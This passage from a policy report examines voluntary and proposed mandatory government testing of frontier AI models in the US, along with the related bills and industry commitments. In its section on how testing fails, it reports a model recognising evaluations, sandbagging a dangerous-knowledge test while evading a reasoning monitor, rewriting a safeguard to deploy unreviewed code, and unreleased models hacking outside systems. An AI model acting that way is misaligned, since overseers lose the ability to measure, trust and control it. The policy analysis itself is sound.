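The fourth row is a problem for the government because Anthropic had let officials test Fable and still suffered a ban, so a developer could reasonably doubt that cooperating would fully protect it. If cooperation at best halves the risk of a ban, then fear of a ban, however strong, cannot by itself justify a 10-day delay. Officials would therefore attract more volunteers by making bans predictable than by making them frightening.

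The calculation assumes that a day of delay costs as much as a day of suspension, which probably understates the cost of suspension. Customers who have built their business around a model may leave for good when it is suspended, while those waiting for a new model mostly keep using the old one. If a day of suspension cost twice as much as a day of delay, the starting figure would fall from 56 to 28 per cent.

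### How voluntary testing fails

Testing fails most simply when a developer doesn't submit its model. The best examples are Anthropic's reported decisions to withhold two models from Britain. There is no documented case of a leading developer refusing American testers in a comparable way, though a private refusal would leave little evidence. In August the NSA's deputy director did not disclose whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased system, according to Defense One.

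A developer can also submit a model too late for testers to do much. Apollo Research, which looks for deception by AI models, had three days to test Astra. In about half of its test runs at the highest setting, Astra's reasoning showed that it suspected it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour it saw were not substantial evidence in either direction. The British institute also ran short of time and could not finish checking how well monitors would catch Astra misbehaving during long tasks. Neither case involved a US agency. No late submission to the US government is documented, mainly because neither the developers nor the government publish the dates.

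Testers sometimes receive a different version of a model from the one the public gets, as happened with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Apollo's copy of Astra was "near-final", which is better, but small changes late in training can still matter.

A model might also deliberately perform differently for the testers. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its score fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate failures. The same monitor had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. No developer is known to have hidden a model's abilities from a government in this way. But an agency that depends on the developer for its copy of the model would struggle to rule this out. Testing the public version later would not reliably expose it, because filters and refusals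 also lower scores.

Some of the most dangerous models may never be reviewed because the company does not plan to release them. The order's 30 days are counted back from a planned release date, which a model kept inside the company does not have. An unreleased OpenAI model has already played a key part in the Hugging Face break-in, alongside GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has not named the model and has since deactivated it. Forlini reported that OpenAI learned of the attack a week after it happened. The usual safeguards were off because the company was running tests.

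In early August Meta disclosed that a model it was still developing had hacked an outside system. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office, reports that an independent testing company had set up the exercise wrongly and left the model able to reach the internet. Both incidents happened during tests, so earlier government access would not automatically make these models safer. Officials would need laboratories that are better isolated than the ones that failed.

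Using a model for ordinary work inside a company also carries some risk. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its own staff with Astra in simulation, and its monitor flagged 34 responses as seriously out of bounds, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the 34, Astra rewrote a safeguard so that it could deploy unreviewed code. These rates are low, but staff give such a model real work before a review in the last month before launch would begin.

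The last danger is that a political quarrel ends the cooperation. No developer is known to have withdrawn from American testing for this reason. Anthropic had the strongest grounds to do so, but it kept working with CAISI while it fought the Pentagon in court. Semafor reported that the Pentagon reaffirmed its ban on Mythos on 3 September, the day Astra launched, although an exception let the NSA experiment with the model.

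The government caused the documented interruption. When Lutnick's department restricted Mythos 5 in June by telling the developer to stop supplying it, parts of the NSA also temporarily lost access, according to Defense One. The NSA was about to take charge of judging frontier models, and Mythos 5 was one of the strongest.

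## Bills that would put testing into law

By September 2026, OpenAI was asking Congress to make safety requirements for its own models mandatory. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that faster AI progress "demands more than voluntary commitments". He wanted Congress to act before it adjourned. Members of both parties had published several proposals by early December, but none had become law.

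### What a law could add to the order

Under Order 14409, a developer can decline to submit a model, and officials have no deadline for answering a developer that asks about one. Congress could require developers to submit certain models and fine those that refuse. It could also publish the standard for deciding which models qualify, give officials a deadline, and let developers challenge the result in court.

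These provisions depend on one another. If companies must wait for the government's tests, a bill needs to set a deadline, or the agency could block a launch by working slowly. The bill also needs to say what happens if officials miss that deadline. A right of appeal is of little use if the threshold is secret.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) came out on 2 June, the day Trump signed the order. It proposed that the most capable models must be evaluated by CAISI before public release. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI wanted a civilian agency in the leading role, which Trump had given to the NSA.

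CAISI would examine a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not stop the model's release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it responded. Congress would set a deadline for the evaluation. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI did not suggest a number of days. A developer could also use up the time by answering testers' questions slowly, unless the period began only once CAISI had all the access it needed. The duty would start only when CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, so it might never start if Congress did not provide the money. Still, publication would put real pressure on a company that ignored a warning. CAISI's findings on unreleased American models have mostly stayed private.

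Anthropic (2026) published its own framework the same month. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one Biden set.

Within six months of enactment, these developers would have to start using at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would get access to the company's most capable models and its unredacted risk reports, then publish a review. It would consider biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research, while Order 14409 covers only hacking. Anthropic hoped a government agency could eventually do this work, but its plan would not at first require companies to submit models to government testers.

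OpenAI's plan is therefore stronger on government access, while Anthropic's is stronger on what happens after a bad test result. Anthropic listed possible remedies, including fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects a violation, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique that borrows OpenAI's title, treats the power to block a release as the central question.

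After the export-control letter of 12 June, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026)). Its framework suggests a process in which the agency could act only on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation, an evaluator who had too little time, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk. The agency might have to ask a court to impose the remedy. If the danger was imminent, it could impose a restriction before going to court, but the restriction would lapse unless a court upheld it within a set period.

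With all these safeguards in place, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could have suspended Fable only if an assessment had found that it posed a significant risk with its filters on. His alarm at Amazon's report would not have been enough. The requirement would protect companies from arbitrary bans, but it could also stop officials from acting on classified intelligence that the independent evaluator had not seen. Anthropic presented the safeguards as options to choose from, so Congress could adopt a looser version.

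### The bills of summer 2026

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft to get comments before formally introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The 269-page draft included reporting duties for frontier developers, mandatory third-party audits and civil penalties (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, *US Federal*).

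Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). It kept the reports and audits but cut the deadline for reporting a serious incident from 15 days to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The largest developers would also undergo continuing assessments by private "independent verification organizations", which a Commerce Department official would license.

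The July bill relied on licensed private examiners rather than government testers. According to the legislative site PolicyRisk, it publicly defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. This definition specifies a level of harm rather than a level of ability. A developer can measure how often its model takes over a simulated network, but would need a long chain of assumptions to estimate how many people might die as a result.

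Penalties for ordinary violations would reach $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The strictest duties would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue. Even a company at that threshold takes in far more each day than a single fine would cost:

$5 billion ÷ 365 ≈ $13.7 million

One continuing violation would therefore cost it about 7 per cent of its revenue, and would cost a larger company a smaller share. A developer in a close race might accept that penalty for a few weeks. Anthropic's proposal would deter large companies better, because its penalties would rise with global revenue and repeated violations.

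According to BillTrack50, a bill-tracking service, the FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders suspending or restricting models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. Violators could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million and criminal charges.

Also on 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which is mainly about emergencies. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

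Lieu used the export-control letter to Anthropic as an argument for the bill. He called export law a "blunt trade instrument" and complained that officials had no defined risk thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. An order to slow a system down would give them an intermediate option. But the Secretary would still need test results from somewhere to know how dangerous a model is. A shutdown order would also do little about a model whose weights are already on other people's computers.

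### Proposals after the midterm elections

Stricter proposals followed the elections of 3 November. On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of bipartisan AI safety legislation (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The outline became a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed the MONITOR Act, and Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act.

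According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026), all three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive.

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It comes closest to the drug-style approval that Kevin Hassett suggested in May, and it would need careful procedures to withstand a free speech challenge. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The White House would dispute this, since it denied that OpenAI needed permission to release GPT-5.6. If officials refused a developer a licence, the developer would have a formal decision to challenge, which OpenAI did not have in June.

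| Proposal | Main duty on developers | Enforcement | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Reports and third-party audits | Civil penalties | June discussion draft, followed by the FRONTIER Act |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the ability to slow or shut down a system | Homeland Security can order its use | Introduced in July, not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Reports, audits and, for the largest developers, continuing private assessment | Daily fines and emergency suspension orders | Referred to committee, since revised |
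| SAFE AI Act | Evaluations under a new Commerce regulator | Government can block dangerous models | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Obtain approval before release | No release without approval | Proposed in the Senate, not enacted |

House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September 2026, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate Republicans blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

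The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Lieu said in August that his bill had to pass in 2026, but that now looks unlikely. The SAFE AI and MONITOR proposals appeared with about a month left, so they will probably matter more as starting points for the next Congress.

### State laws, and what Congress might override

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI models built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish plans for managing severe risks and to tell the state about serious safety incidents.

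These duties do not amount to government testing before release. A developer could publish a thorough plan, follow it and launch a model that no official had ever used. An incident report helps officials respond after something has gone wrong. The plans could still help government testers with access to a model compare its behaviour with the company's promises.

In September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws that may increase the supply of qualified testers. SB 813 sets up state certification for independent AI evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. OpenAI supported both, although Lehane wrote that the company preferred a federal requirement for independent assessments, with consistent rules on security and access to sensitive information.

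Congress could override, or preempt, such state laws. The Great American AI Act draft would have restricted state regulation of AI model development for three years, and Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws that impose new duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting.

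If Congress stopped states from requiring outside audits and set weak federal requirements, developers might face less mandatory scrutiny than before. OpenAI wanted Congress to override state laws on frontier risks once a comprehensive federal framework covered the same risks. Anthropic would accept this only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the toughest measures in its own framework, and only for the functions Congress had taken over.

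Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, told Senate leaders in September that federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed. The latest bills are closer to this position than earlier ones were, and none of the three that Hashim and colleagues compared would override stronger state laws.

### Limits that the companies set themselves

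While Congress debated, the companies made further promises. In a September essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators embedded access to its systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to match the commitment. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay but made no similar promises, according to Lau and colleagues.

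Four people who paid for the companies' chatbots then filed a proposed class action, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. Whatever its merits, the lawsuit shows that private agreements can expose companies to antitrust claims. Companies that follow a statutory limit do not have to agree with their competitors on how fast to develop their products.

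On 29 September the leaders of six companies signed an accord with Trump that included independent external auditors and an independent committee to review their findings. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Lau and colleagues describe the accord as voluntary, so the means of enforcing that deadline are weak.

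In the September article, Lehane also called for developers to share standards on when AI development should slow or stop. OpenAI would work on voluntary standards with other laboratories while pressing Congress for compulsory ones. Lehane did not propose a measure of AI ability or a level at which developers should stop.

Lau and colleagues report that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and announced three days later that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. The company made both decisions itself and could reverse them. Limits that several developers agreed on would also depend on consent, because a developer could refuse to join, or could leave once a limit began to hurt it.

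### The case against a mandate

Opponents of compulsory testing worry most about delay. David Sacks argued in May that reviews would slow American companies and help China. A law would delay competing American companies equally, but not a Chinese developer that released its model only outside the United States.

The effect of a testing law would also depend on how it treated updates. If a company released a new version every month and each one needed a 30-day review, the company would always have a model under review. OpenAI therefore wanted clear thresholds for when a later version needs a new evaluation. These thresholds would have to add up small changes, or a developer could avoid review by splitting a large improvement into several small releases.

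Political misuse is harder to guard against. The day after Lutnick's letter, the Cato Institute (2026) criticised AI policy decisions that seemed disconnected from "a reasoned, transparent, and thorough process". Such decisions could be a reason not to give the officials who make them more power, but Lieu concluded instead that Congress should replace improvisation with rules. His argument is somewhat persuasive because Lutnick restricted Fable without any new law.

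A new law would leave existing powers in place unless Congress expressly limited them. The July FRONTIER Act would also have given an emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department had just restricted Anthropic's models. A developer might win an appeal against an emergency order and then receive another export-control letter. To protect companies from arbitrary treatment, a testing law would also have to stop the government from using export controls in this way.

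Critics can also doubt that the government has enough experts. CAISI has a small staff, and a legal duty to test every leading model by a deadline could lead to rushed work. OpenAI proposed strengthening CAISI first, with permanent legal status, more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. This is sensible, but testing would stay voluntary in the meantime, while models improve quickly.

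The July FRONTIER Act would have used private evaluators instead. Private evaluators could expand faster than a government office, but they would generally lack the NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers, and companies might choose the most lenient ones. Anthropic suggested that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best to developers. The bill would have required conflict-of-interest rules and regular checks by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

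A duty to submit models before public release would also miss those that a company uses only internally. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other signatories asked for models to be examined before internal use as well. Under OpenAI's plan, organisations certified by CAISI would assess such models periodically. This could be less disruptive than a review before each internal use, but an assessment might come too late.
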